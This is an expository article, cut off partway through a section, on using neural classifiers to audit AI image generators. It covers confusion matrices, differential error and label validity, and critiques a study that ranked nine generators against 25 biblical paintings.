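# Using Off-the-Shelf Neural Classifiers to Compare AI-Generated Images with Human Artworks

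## Image generators, classifiers and what an audit measures

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written prompt, such as "a person working as a carpenter". Advertisers, publishers and churches now use these pictures, and researchers have begun to ask what the generators tend to draw. A tendency only shows across many pictures. For example, two hundred pictures of male carpenters from a prompt that mentions no gender would be evidence of a tendency, but someone would have to look at every picture to find it.

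An audit measures properties of a generator's output to judge the generator or rank it against others. Many audits use other neural networks to count the people in each picture, label each figure's gender and age, or score the picture's mood. Any ranking based on these measurements can be no more accurate than the networks that made them. Some audits also compare the results with the same measurements of paintings by human artists.

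### The generator and the networks that label its pictures

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) divides current image generators into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, the generative backbone turns random noise into a compressed picture over a series of steps. A decoder then expands the compressed picture into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different picture from the same prompt, which is why auditors often run each prompt dozens or hundreds of times.

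A classifier does the reverse of an image generator. It takes in pixels and gives a score to each label on a list, and the label with the highest score wins. Its developers trained it on labeled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matched the labels. An off-the-shelf classifier is one that somebody trained earlier for another purpose and that the auditor applies unchanged. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) compares three common ones: DeepFace, a collection of networks trained on face portraits; FairFace, a single network that predicts gender and race; and CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

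CLIP does not need a fixed list of labels. The auditor writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and assigns the picture to the sentence CLIP scores as more similar to it (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024, *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*). In other audits, the auditor gives the picture to a model that answers in words and asks it, "What is the gender of the person?"

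Finding the people is a separate task, done by a person detector, which draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The auditor picks a cut-off and counts the boxes that score above it. A high cut-off leaves out half-hidden people in the background, and a low one may count statues as people.

### The steps of an audit

Most audits follow the same basic steps, and *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) documents its own in enough detail to follow. The researchers first chose 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and occupations, all meant to be gender-neutral. They wrote each prompt in five wordings (using terms such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague") and ran each wording 40 times through each of five generators. This produced 200 images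 per prompt from each generator, or 3,217,000 in all.

They then used YOLOv10, a person detector, to draw boxes around the people in the pictures. They discarded pictures without a person, pictures in which nobody had a recognisable gender, and pictures that showed both a man and a woman. If fewer than 100 of a generator's 200 pictures for a prompt remained, they discarded all of that generator's pictures for that prompt. This left 2,293,295 pictures, about 71 per cent.

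Discarding images is also a measurement, subject to a neural network's errors, and it changes which images the result describes. The shares that Girrbach and colleagues report hold only for pictures without a recognisable mix of men and women. The same filter would remove much of a collection of history paintings, because these often show mixed crowds.

To label the people, they cut out each box and passed it to InternVL2-8B, a model that answers questions about images, with a choice of "female", "male" or "unclear". Cutting out the figure keeps a background such as a kitchen or a garage from influencing the answer. They labelled the pictures before they finished discarding, because they needed the labels to remove mixed pictures. For each prompt they then computed a female ratio, F / (F + M), where F and M are the numbers of pictures labelled female and male. The ratio was about 1 per cent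 for carpentry and similar jobs. Finally, they compared the generators, which gave similar results and generally produced more men than women.

Other audits compare each generator with an outside standard. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, ran 150 prompts a hundred times each through three generators, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the apparent race of each figure, and compared the shares with the US census. Their yardstick is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

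TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If a generator draws 70 per cent white figures and 30 per cent others, and the census shares are 60 and 40 per cent, the distance is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The three generators' average distances were 0.310, 0.312 and 0.452, with the first two too close to rank with confidence.

The practice is common. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured bias by assigning labels to pictures, some through human annotators and many through networks such as CLIP and FairFace. More recent audits are larger:

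- Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, wrote 47,040 prompts, generated eight pictures for each, and labelled sex, race and age with a model they had first adapted to the task.
- Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, used three networks to score the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 generators.
- *GLEaN* (2026) reports gender, skin tone, age and emotion for 40 prompts, with a classification tool labelling more than 1,000 pictures per prompt.

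Classifiers appeal mostly because they can label far more images than people can. For *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), four authors labelled about 2,400 pictures by hand. At five seconds a picture, labelling the 3.2 million pictures of Girrbach and colleagues would take one person nearly 4,500 hours. Expert judgement takes longer still. *Seeing The Words* (Makimei, Wang and van Peursen, 2025), which audited nine generators against 25 biblical paintings, calls a careful check of clothes, architecture and anatomy impossible for hundreds or thousands of images. Luo and colleagues consider automation "essential for scale" but concede that it is an approximation. These are good reasons to use a classifier, but they are not evidence that its labels are correct. Even a large audit can include a few hundred hand labels to check them.

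### The confusion matrix

Those few hundred labels come from a validation sample, a random subset of the audited images that people label to measure the classifier's errors. The label people assign, called the human label, is treated as the true class. A confusion matrix counts how often the classifier gives each label to images in each true class. The invented numbers below describe 100 figures from generated images and 100 from paintings. In each set, people labeled 40 figures as women and 60 as men.

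| Source | Human label | Classifier: woman | Classifier: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Woman | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Generated images | Man | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Paintings | Woman | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Paintings | Man | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. It is (36 + 57) / 100, or 93 per cent, for the generated images and 78 per cent for the paintings. Recall is the share of one class that the classifier labels correctly. For women it is 36 / 40, or 90 per cent, in both sets. For men it is 95 per cent in the generated images but only 70 per cent in the paintings, where robes and long hair might cause a network trained on modern photographs to mislabel men.

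Without a validation sample, an auditor has only the column totals. The auditor would conclude from them that women make up 39 per cent of the generated figures and 54 per cent of the painted ones, a gap of 15 points where people see none. This false gap comes from differential error, which means that the classifier's error rate differs between the groups compared. If the classifier had done as badly on the generated images as on the paintings, both totals would have been 54 per cent, with no gap. A classifier that is worse overall can therefore give a better comparison, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether a comparison is accurate.

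The confusion matrix for a person detector has no count of true negatives. An auditor can count people with a box, people without one, and boxes around something else, but not the places where nobody stands and no box appears. Accuracy as defined above is therefore undefined, and the evaluation relies more on recall.

The same table works when people do the sorting. In a survey for *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025), participants mistook about 28 per cent of AI-generated pictures for human work and about 20 per cent of human pictures for AI, so their recall was about 72 per cent for generated pictures and 80 per cent for human ones.

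Domain shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is applied to, is often suspected when results differ as they do between the two halves of the invented table. Alvero and colleagues report results that suggest how large its effect might be. Their main attractiveness network's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on held-out faces from its own training collection, where 1 would be perfect. On a sample of the faces in their audit, the correlation fell to 0.48. Some of the drop comes from a change of raters, since observers in China rated the training collection and US adults rated the audit's sample.

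Their audit also contains a real case of what looks like differential error, this time between generators. Over three successive versions of the generator Midjourney, the lead of generated faces over photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.77 to 0.36 standard deviations in the networks' scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.57 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in human ratings. Alvero and colleagues suspect that networks trained on real photographs are less sensitive to whatever makes the newer synthetic faces appealing, though they did not test this.

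Paintings and AI-generated imitations differ in ways that a viewer may never notice. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, converted both kinds into the lists of numbers that CLIP uses internally and plotted them along the two directions in which those numbers vary most. The two kinds largely separated, although the procedure used no labels, and they stayed apart after conversion to greyscale, cropping and heavy shrinking. Changing each pixel by at most 5 per cent of the brightness range, which is nearly invisible to people, could move a picture a long way along the main direction. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a network's error rates are the same for both kinds of picture. These results don't prove that CLIP mislabels anyone's gender in a painting, however, since the separating direction may have nothing to do with gender.

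### Label accuracy and validity

Label accuracy is easily confused with validity. A classifier's labels are accurate if they match the labels people would give, and valid if they capture what the audit claims to measure.

Measuring label accuracy depends on people agreeing about the labels, and they agree only partly. A classifier cannot meaningfully match human labels more closely than people match each other's. Two members of Mucher's team independently labelled 300 of the team's generated images. Their agreement was 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.715. For the label "Hispanic", agreement among all three was only 0.463 on a related scale, and Gemini tended to assign that label to figures the people had labelled white.

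A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on where the correct labels come from. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 1,832 generated faces and took the correct gender from the prompt, for instance "a group of three Black women". CLIP scored 99.9 per cent and DeepFace 92.7 per cent. Luo and colleagues had ten annotators label 1,000 generated images, on which CLIP reached 87.2 per cent for sex and 37.9 per cent for age. The first set kept only pictures in which a face detector had found exactly the requested number of faces, which probably removed many of the hard cases. Prompts are also less dependable than human labels as a standard because, as *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) points out, a mismatch between prompt and classifier may be the generator's failure to follow instructions.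 Girrbach and colleagues did use human labels, and their model got 228 of 229 right, but on a separate benchmark and not on the images they audited. A classifier's accuracy on one set of images is not a reliable guide to its accuracy on another.

Validity is a separate problem, because even a perfect classifier can measure the wrong thing. A person detector might correctly count thirteen people in a generated Last Supper where everyone is wearing a business suit. That count would be almost useless as a measure of how faithfully the image renders the scene.

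Gender is a milder case. Wan and colleagues note that a picture can show only perceived gender, the gender viewers attribute to a figure from its appearance, and not anyone's identity. An audit can justifiably report gender if it claims to measure only this perception. Attractiveness is harder. One of the networks in the audit by Alvero and colleagues scored faces from male prompts slightly higher than faces from female prompts, by 0.15 standard deviations, while another scored the female ones higher by 0.92. Each was trained on a different collection of ratings, so both could match their own raters' judgements and still disagree. Researchers can't determine whether generators draw women as more attractive than men without specifying whose standard they are using, so Alvero and colleagues decline to treat any of the scores as the truth about beauty. More hand labelling can expose inaccurate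 labels and help correct for them, but it can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing.

### Shares and similarities

Audits also make two kinds of claim. The first describes a share within a single generator's output, for example that 10 per cent of the engineers it draws are women. To support it, an auditor needs to know how the classifier errs on that generator's pictures. The second, that 10 per cent is too low, also requires a target, which the auditor must choose independently of the classifier. Smith and colleagues distinguish audits that aim for equal shares from audits that aim to mirror real-world statistics, and 10 per cent can be far from one target and close to the other.

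No such outside figure exists for a claim that one generator's images are closer to human art than another's. There is no census of the people in Baroque paintings, for example, so someone has to measure the reference set, the human artworks with which the audit compares the generated images. If the same network measures both sets, its errors on the paintings affect the result along with its errors on the generated images. If people measure the artworks, the audit compares human judgments with a network's output. Either method can introduce differential error.

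The claim also depends on which paintings are in the reference set and which properties the auditor compared. Comparing averages is especially likely to miss differences. For example, a generator that put exactly five people in every picture would have the same average count as a reference set in which half the paintings had two people and half had eight.

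## An audit of nine generators against 25 biblical paintings

In a pilot project at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Makimei and colleagues compared AI-generated pictures of five Bible stories with paintings of the same stories. Their audit is unusually easy to examine because the three researchers published their images, code and results. In June 2023 they collected 7,116 pictures from nine generators: Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and seven variants of Stable Diffusion, an open model that other developers can modify. The researchers refer to the variants by initials (CV, PH, SAI, DA, NS, SG and RW).

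The stories were the expulsion of Adam and Eve from Eden, the building of the Tower of Babel, Abraham's near-sacrifice of Isaac, the Last Supper, and the finding of the infant Moses in the Nile. For each story the researchers chose five Renaissance or Baroque paintings, 25 in all, and ran them through the same networks as the generated pictures.

Each prompt was just a passage of scripture, without an instruction such as "paint the Last Supper". The researchers shortened the Babel and Last Supper passages because they exceeded the generators' limits. Scripture makes an awkward prompt. Much of the Last Supper passage is conversation, for example, and DALL·E 2 mostly turned it into unreadable lettering. A generator that produced a bad image might therefore still be able to draw the scene from a plain description.

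The audit's prompts seem not to come from the King James Version, which the researchers name as their source. In the audit's prompt, Pharaoh's daughter sees a "basket" among the reeds. The King James Version has "ark", as van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah point out in *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination* (2025), a follow-up to the audit. The prompt's wording appears to be that of the twentieth-century Revised Standard Version. The researchers wonder whether the King James Version's archaic English led the generators to add halos and crosses, but it can't have done so if the prompts came from another translation.

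The generators in the audit have since been retired or superseded. OpenAI shut off developers' access to DALL·E 2 on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models. By November, OpenAI had scheduled even gpt-image-2, a model from April 2026, for retirement the following February. Midjourney now uses version 8.1 by default. The 2023 ranking is therefore not useful for choosing a generator today. An auditor could apply the same method to newer generators, but most of the method's problems would remain.

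### How the pictures became scores

The researchers measured each picture with three kinds of network. Detectron2, a person detector, counted the people, with a confidence cut-off of 0.8. The Levi–Hassner network, a small face classifier, labelled people as male or female and estimated their ages. A sentiment network, trained on the images from 1,269 tweets, scored each picture from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It also scored each of 64 patches in an eight-by-eight grid.

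The researchers admit that all three networks make mistakes on these pictures. The detector misses figures, the gender labels are often wrong for long-haired men in robes, and the sentiment values tend to rise with brightness. Even with perfect networks, the ranking would depend on how the researchers turned the measurements into scores.

For the number of people, they compared averages:

people score = |average in generated pictures − average in paintings| / largest number in any picture

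In the worked example, 50 generated pictures contain 5.4 people on average and the most crowded contains 16, which gives a value of 5.4 / 16 = 0.34. The paintings have an assumed value of 0.43 on the same scale, or about 6.9 people. The score is the difference, 0.09, or roughly one and a half people. A lower score is better, and 0 means the averages are identical.

Dividing by the largest number puts every score between 0 and 1, but the scale then depends on a single picture. If the most crowded picture had contained ten people instead of sixteen, the same gap of one and a half people would have produced a score of 0.15. The number of people would then have had more weight in the final average, even though the typical picture was the same.

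For gender, the researchers used a different rule. They compared each generated picture with each painting, took the absolute difference in the number of women (or men), and averaged over all the pairs:

D = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the number in the i-th of n generated pictures, and yⱼ is the number in the j-th of m paintings. They then divided D by the largest number, as before.

The two rules can favour opposite generators. For example, the audit reports that the detector found an average of 1.6 people in the five paintings of Isaac, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.1402. Only the counts 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 fit these figures. (The 0 must be a miss by the detector, as the scene needs at least Abraham and Isaac.) Suppose one generator reproduces these proportions exactly, so that the detector finds no people in a fifth of its pictures, one in a fifth, two in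 two-fifths and three in a fifth, while another generator puts exactly two people in every picture.

| Imaginary generator | Difference between averages | Average difference over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as the paintings | 0 | 1.12 |
| Always two people | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The rule for the number of people favours the generator with the same spread as the paintings, but the rule for gender would favour one that always gives the same mid-range value, because that value is never far from any painting's. The overall score combines both kinds of rule.

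This could matter for Midjourney, whose pictures the researchers found limited in variety, with similar compositions, settings and styles. It probably didn't gain much on the number of people, where it ranks in the middle on the audit's measure of spread, but it's unclear whether it gained elsewhere.

For age, the researchers sorted people into ten age groups and compared the number in each group. For sentiment, they compared the values of whole pictures, then of patches in the same position. A mirror image of a painting could therefore differ from the original on the patch comparison, even though its mood is the same.

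The overall score is the unweighted average of all these scores. The researchers call it a proof of concept and don't argue that a difference in age matters as much as a difference in sentiment. They do state their assumption that greater similarity to the human artworks is better.

### The ranking

The table gives the overall scores for each story. The audit's overall average implies Midjourney's figure for Eden.

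| Generator | Eden | Babel | Isaac | Last Supper | Moses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | about 0.125 | 0.1196 | 0.1219 | 0.1286 | 0.1448 | 0.1279 |
| PH | 0.1237 | 0.1309 | 0.1407 | 0.1662 | 0.1613 | 0.1446 |
| SAI | 0.1261 | 0.1347 | 0.1223 | 0.1743 | 0.1657 | 0.1446 |
| SG | 0.1417 | 0.1322 | 0.1364 | 0.1508 | 0.1597 | 0.1460 |
| CV | 0.1208 | 0.1340 | 0.1219 | 0.1926 | 0.1690 | 0.1477 |
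| RW | 0.1508 | 0.1384 | 0.1216 | 0.1788 | 0.1665 | 0.1512 |
| DA | 0.1275 | 0.1302 | 0.1515 | 0.2019 | 0.1698 | 0.1562 |
| NS | 0.1285 | 0.1358 | 0.1245 | 0.2087 | 0.1840 | 0.1563 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.1852 | 0.1384 | 0.1333 | 0.2490 | 0.1883 | 0.1788 |

Midjourney ranks first, DALL·E 2 ranks last, and the Stable Diffusion variants score between 0.1446 and 0.1563. The researchers call Midjourney "significantly better" than the Stable Diffusion variants, but they report no significance test or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change with different generated images or paintings.

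A rough check on the ranking is to leave out each story in turn and average the other four. Midjourney stays first and DALL·E 2 last every time, so neither place depends on a single story. Midjourney's margin is less stable. Without the Last Supper, its lead over the runner-up falls from about 0.017 to 0.009, and the runner-up is CV, which was fifth in the full ranking. CV also scored better than Midjourney on Eden, and RW was ahead of Midjourney by 0.0003 on Isaac.

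The middle of the ranking is not very reliable, partly because of an apparent arithmetic error. SG's five scores average 0.1442, but its printed average is 0.1460. The other complete rows agree with their printed averages. The error could be in SG's average or in at least one of its scores. If the scores are right, SG belongs in second place instead of fourth.

DALL·E 2's last place has better support, because the researchers also looked at the pictures. For Babel they found mostly dry landscapes and forests, with no sign of the story, and for Moses they found photographic pictures of women, some in modern or Victorian dress. The detector detected no people in more than 90 per cent of DALL·E 2's Last Supper pictures. Anyone who looked quickly through the pictures would probably have ranked DALL·E 2 last without using a classifier.

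The researchers also remark that the number of people in Midjourney's pictures is close to the number in the paintings. Over all five stories the averages are 3.78 and 3.88, a gap of only 0.10. But the gaps for individual stories are much larger, and they cancel out:

| Story | Paintings | Midjourney | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eden | 2.20 | 1.87 | −0.33 |
| Babel | 2.60 | 3.14 | +0.54 |
| Isaac | 1.60 | 2.95 | +1.35 |
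| Last Supper | 9.60 | 8.10 | −1.50 |
| Moses | 3.40 | 2.82 | −0.58 |

The average absolute gap is 0.86 people. Midjourney's pictures of Isaac had nearly twice as many detected people as the paintings, while SAI's average of 1.82 was much closer to theirs.

### Errors in the published figures

SG's average is not the only figure that doesn't fit. The audit's prose and tables disagree in several places, and some of the table entries look like copying mistakes:

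- The researchers write that Midjourney had the best sentiment score for every story. For Moses, however, PH (0.140) and SAI (0.1396) both did better than Midjourney (0.1424).
- CV and PH have identical entries for the Last Supper in all six rows on people and gender, down to the fourth decimal place. Their overall scores for that story are quite different, at 0.1926 and 0.1662.
- Midjourney's pictures of Eden supposedly contained 0.6212 males and 0.5682 females on average, but 1.8712 people. The numbers would add up if the female average had been swapped with the figure for its spread, 1.2500.
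- SAI's Last Supper pictures have averages of 3.34 males, 0.84 females and 3.34 people in total.
- PH's overall figure for the spread in the number of people, 0.8466, is the same as its figure for Moses alone. The average over the five stories would be 1.71.
- The prose describes females as dominant in the Moses scenes and the generators' averages as similar to those of the paintings. In the table, the paintings have 2.0 males and 1.4 females on average, while Midjourney's pictures have 0.34 and 2.48.

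The last discrepancy might come from wrong gender labels rather than a misprint. The others look clerical and don't necessarily affect the ranking, since the researchers may have calculated the overall scores directly from their data. Rerunning the published code could settle the question. Until then, differences of a few thousandths between the Stable Diffusion variants are not worth interpreting.

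### Five paintings per story

The audit includes 7,116 generated pictures, but each comparison also depends on just five paintings. Generating more pictures would reduce the uncertainty about a generator's output, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few paintings.

The five Babel paintings are too few and too varied to establish how many people a typical Babel painting contains. The detector found an average of 2.6 people in them, with a standard deviation of 2.70. If they were a random sample of such paintings, the standard error of their average would be 2.70 / √5 = 1.21. With five observations, a conventional 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from below zero to about 6. The averages of all nine generators, from 0.02 to 3.14 people, fall inside it. The interval is approximate, because the paintings aren't a random sample and counts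 of people don't follow a bell curve.

The same calculation for the Last Supper gives an interval of about 6 to 13 detected people. Midjourney's average of 8.1 is inside this interval, and the other eight generators' averages are outside it, the nearest being SG's at 5.6. For this story, comparison with the paintings does seem to separate Midjourney from the rest, at least by the number of people detected.

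When the reference set is small, the choice of a single painting can also change which of two generators is closer to the paintings. On Babel, Midjourney averaged 3.14 people and SAI 1.81, so Midjourney was closer to the five paintings' average of 2.6. Replacing one of those paintings with another in which the detector found one fewer person would have lowered the average to 2.4 and made SAI closer.

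Five paintings may also amount to less than five independent pieces of evidence. Painters learned from each other and repeated themselves. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah mention that Poussin painted the finding of Moses three times, and that Rembrandt based a 1626 painting of Balaam on one by Pieter Lastman. Paintings from the same tradition are likely to share details such as the number of attendants or the placing of the main figure. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

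effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of paintings and ρ is the correlation between paintings from the same tradition. If ρ were 0.5, five paintings from one tradition would provide as much information about religious painting in general as 1.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for these paintings, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A claim limited to one tradition would lose less information, but it should then refer to "Baroque painting" rather than "human art".

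The choice of period could also favour some generators. In their follow-up, van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah explain the preference for Renaissance and Baroque works by their naturalistic style, in contrast to the more symbolic and static style of the Middle Ages. Naturalistic paintings are probably easier for a network trained on photographs to process, but they are also a closer match for generators that tend towards realism, as Midjourney did. Makimei and colleagues connect Midjourney's success with the period's interest in realistic detail. The ranking might have been different with Byzantine icons or medieval manuscripts as the reference set, and the researchers leave such comparisons to future work.

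The reference paintings should also be independent of the generators, because if a generator was trained on them, similarity could come from copying. The researchers found that some Stable Diffusion pictures of Babel closely resembled Pieter Bruegel's 1563 painting, and they suggest that Midjourney's results may partly reflect Renaissance art in its training data. A copy would score well on nearly every measure, because the networks would probably make the same mistakes on it as on the original.

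Famous paintings make this more likely because the internet has so many reproductions of them. Outsiders could search for the paintings in LAION-5B, the public collection of more than five billion captioned images that Stable Diffusion's developers used, but Midjourney has not disclosed its training data. Using less famous paintings would reduce the risk for both generators.

### The missing baseline

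Midjourney's score of 0.1279 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the paintings differ from each other. The scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, but its useful range is evidently much narrower, because DALL·E 2 scored only 0.1788 with hardly any people in its pictures.

The researchers could have computed a baseline from the data they already had by taking one painting out of the reference set, treating it as a generated image, and scoring it against the other four paintings of the same story. Repeating this for all 25 paintings would show what scores real Renaissance and Baroque paintings get.

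The published figures allow part of this comparison for the number of people in the Isaac paintings. The classifier detected 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 people, so each painting differs from the other four by an average of 1.4. The imaginary generator that always drew two people differed from the paintings by an average of only 0.8. By this measure, it is more like the paintings than they are like each other. That result follows directly from the rule, but it would be absurd to treat it as a judgment of the generator's art.

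If the paintings' own scores averaged 0.18, Midjourney would again be closer to the paintings than they are to one another on average, and even DALL·E 2 would fall within the normal range. If they averaged 0.05, all nine generators would be far from human art, and Midjourney's lead would be a small difference between poor imitations. The generators' ranking would be the same in both cases. A single painting's score is noisier than a generator's average over many pictures, so for a fair comparison the researchers could score generated pictures one at a time, also against four paintings.

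### Similarity as a standard of quality

A generator that follows the biblical text more closely can receive a worse score. The Last Supper should show thirteen people, Jesus and twelve disciples, but the detector missed some of the figures in the paintings and found an average of 9.6. A generator whose images always contained thirteen detected people would be 3.4 away from that average, while Midjourney, with 8.1, was 1.5 away.

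The networks didn't identify a child in any of the five Moses paintings, perhaps because the baby's face was too small. Some generators drew the baby's face large and clear, which made their images less similar to the paintings on the age measure, even though the story is about finding a baby.

These examples depend on network errors, but the standard would be doubtful even with perfect measurements, because painters also departed from the text. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah describe Poussin's 1651 *Finding of Moses*, which places buildings reminiscent of Greece and Rome in a landscape that looks more European than Egyptian. They don't think inaccuracy is a good reason to rank human art above generated art, because a critic who objects to skyscrapers behind a generated Last Supper would find it hard to excuse medieval castles behind a painted one.

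The biblical text leaves many details open. The Moses passage mentions "maidens" without giving a number, and van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah cite later traditions that disagree about who was present and who entered the water. Painters had to choose these details themselves, so the average of five painters' choices is evidence about painting, but it doesn't make a different number of attendants wrong.

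The scores are also a doubtful measure of similarity to paintings in any ordinary sense. When Makimei and colleagues compared the Babel pictures by eye, Stable Diffusion seemed to draw on traditional paintings of the tower, while Midjourney's pictures of building work reminded them of cartoons or children's Bibles. Two of the Midjourney pictures showed LEGO figures on a construction site. Yet Midjourney scored best for Babel, at 0.1196, compared with 0.1302 to 0.1384 for the Stable Diffusion variants.

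DALL·E 2's Babel score is a more serious problem for the method. DALL·E 2's pictures contained almost no people (0.02 on average) and, the researchers judged, had nothing to do with the story. The generator still scored 0.1384, the same as RW and only 0.019 behind Midjourney. None of the networks was designed to detect towers. The paintings had few detected people, so empty landscapes lost little on that measure, and the rest of the score came from gender, age and sentiment. The method is a poor test of whether a generator's images depict the passage, because it scored empty forests the same as attempts at the Tower of Babel.

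The researchers recognise much of this. They assessed religious accuracy and aesthetics by eye because they didn't think the networks could fully assess either, and they leave objects such as the altar, the knife and the wood for later work. They note that a cross in a picture of the Last Supper is an anachronism, however well drawn. They also ask whether a skyscraper in place of the Tower of Babel is inaccurate, creative or both. Under their scoring rule, such creativity cannot improve the score.

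Human opinion can't simply replace the classifiers, because the roughly fifty people the researchers surveyed also gave varied answers. An audit based on people's judgements would need to report their disagreement as well as any average.

The ranking nevertheless influenced later research. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah chose Midjourney for their follow-up because it had "performed best in terms of accuracy" in the earlier project. That is a stronger claim than the overall score supports, although the researchers' own inspection also favoured Midjourney on most of the stories. In the follow-up, they also raise a problem with the standard itself, which is that generators "improve" partly by imitating human pictures more successfully, and this makes their work more predictable.

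Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah compared Midjourney's pictures with works from art history and concluded that the human works were no more accurate and that the main difference was in emotional and symbolic depth. In Poussin's painting, for instance, Moses' mother wears blue, the colour of the Virgin Mary, as part of a traditional reading of Moses as a forerunner of Christ. The audit's networks have no label for this symbolism, and a generator could match the painting's people, ages and brightness without reproducing it.

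Another approach is to measure how viewers respond. *Synthetic Sacredness* (2026) showed human and AI-generated biblical scenes to focus groups in a single-blind study and analysed what participants said. The AI pictures often produced a stronger immediate emotional reaction, though it judged the effect limited. Immediate emotion is also a debatable standard for religious art, but a generator can meet it without resembling any particular set of paintings.

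## Counting people in paintings and generated images

The biblical audit first counts the people in each picture. Its gender and age scores depend on this step, because the face classifier receives only the figures the person detector puts a box around.

### From pixels to a count

The audit's detector, Detectron2, uses a design called Mask R-CNN. A fifty-layer network first converts the picture into a grid of numbers describing what appears at each place. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later ones to larger shapes. A smaller network then uses the grid to propose regions, which are rectangles that might contain an object. One picture can produce a thousand regions, many overlapping.

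For each region, the detector takes the matching part of the grid, reduces it to a fixed size and passes it through a final set of layers. These layers score the region for each class, such as person, dog or chair, and adjust the edges of the box to fit the object better. Another branch traces the object's outline (the "mask"), which isn't used for counting.

The detector usually draws several boxes around the same person, so it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any others that overlap it heavily. This can make it miss people in a crowd, because the boxes around two disciples leaning together can overlap as much as two boxes around one disciple.

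The auditor then applies a confidence cut-off, or threshold, to determine which of the remaining boxes count as people. The invented figures below are for one picture of thirteen people.

| Threshold | People found | People missed | False boxes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raises recall from 54 to 92 per cent but reduces precision, the share of boxes that contain a person, from 100 to 71 per cent. At 0.5 the count is correct only because the detector misses two people and draws two boxes around something else, perhaps a dog and a curtain. A correct count is therefore weak evidence that the detector found the right figures.

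Makimei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, which is higher than in some other work, though they call it "relatively low" and suggest trying a lower one. Meyer, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing*, used 0.25 when they tested a detector on art, and Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, used 0.5 as a realistic setting for a newer detector. Different detectors' scores aren't on a common scale, so an auditor can't simply copy a threshold from one to another. The only good way to choose a threshold is to try several on pictures that people have labelled.

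The threshold can also affect a comparison between paintings and generated images. Suppose most painted figures score between 0.6 and 0.9 and most generated ones score above 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would keep nearly all the figures in both sets, while 0.8 would remove many of the painted figures and few of the generated ones.

### The cross-depiction problem

The audit's detector was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. A network trained on photographs often can't recognise a person in an oil painting or a stick drawing, though a child can. Researchers call this the cross-depiction problem.

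One likely cause is that networks rely more on texture than people do. *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (Kadish, Risi and Løvlie, 2021) points out that art tends to convey objects through their shape, so a network that has learned the texture of photographed skin and cloth is at a disadvantage. Painters also use poses and viewpoints that are rare in snapshots.

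Some of what a network learns from photographs carries over to art. Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016), in *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, found that the first three or four layers worked about as well on art as on photographs, while the later ones benefited from retraining. They also tested whether the arrangement of a figure's parts mattered, by removing the information about where in a region each feature appeared. Their best detector's average precision, a measure explained below, fell from 59 to 40 per cent, so the layout of the body is evidently useful for detecting people in art, even when the style is unfamiliar.

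The audit's type of detector can lose much of its accuracy on unusual images. *COCO-O* (2023) reports results on sketches and other unusual images of the same kinds of objects as COCO. A Mask R-CNN with the same fifty-layer network as the audit's detector scored 38.2 on COCO and 17.1 on the unusual images. These scores cover many kinds of object, so they don't show how many people the detector would miss in a Renaissance painting.

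### Tests on People-Art

The main test for detecting people in art is People-Art, a collection of images that Westlake and colleagues introduced. It covers 43 styles (41 art movements, plus photographs and cartoons). Annotators drew a box around each figure, and a detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn one enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For example, a box of the right size placed a third of its width too far to the left has an overlap of 0.5.

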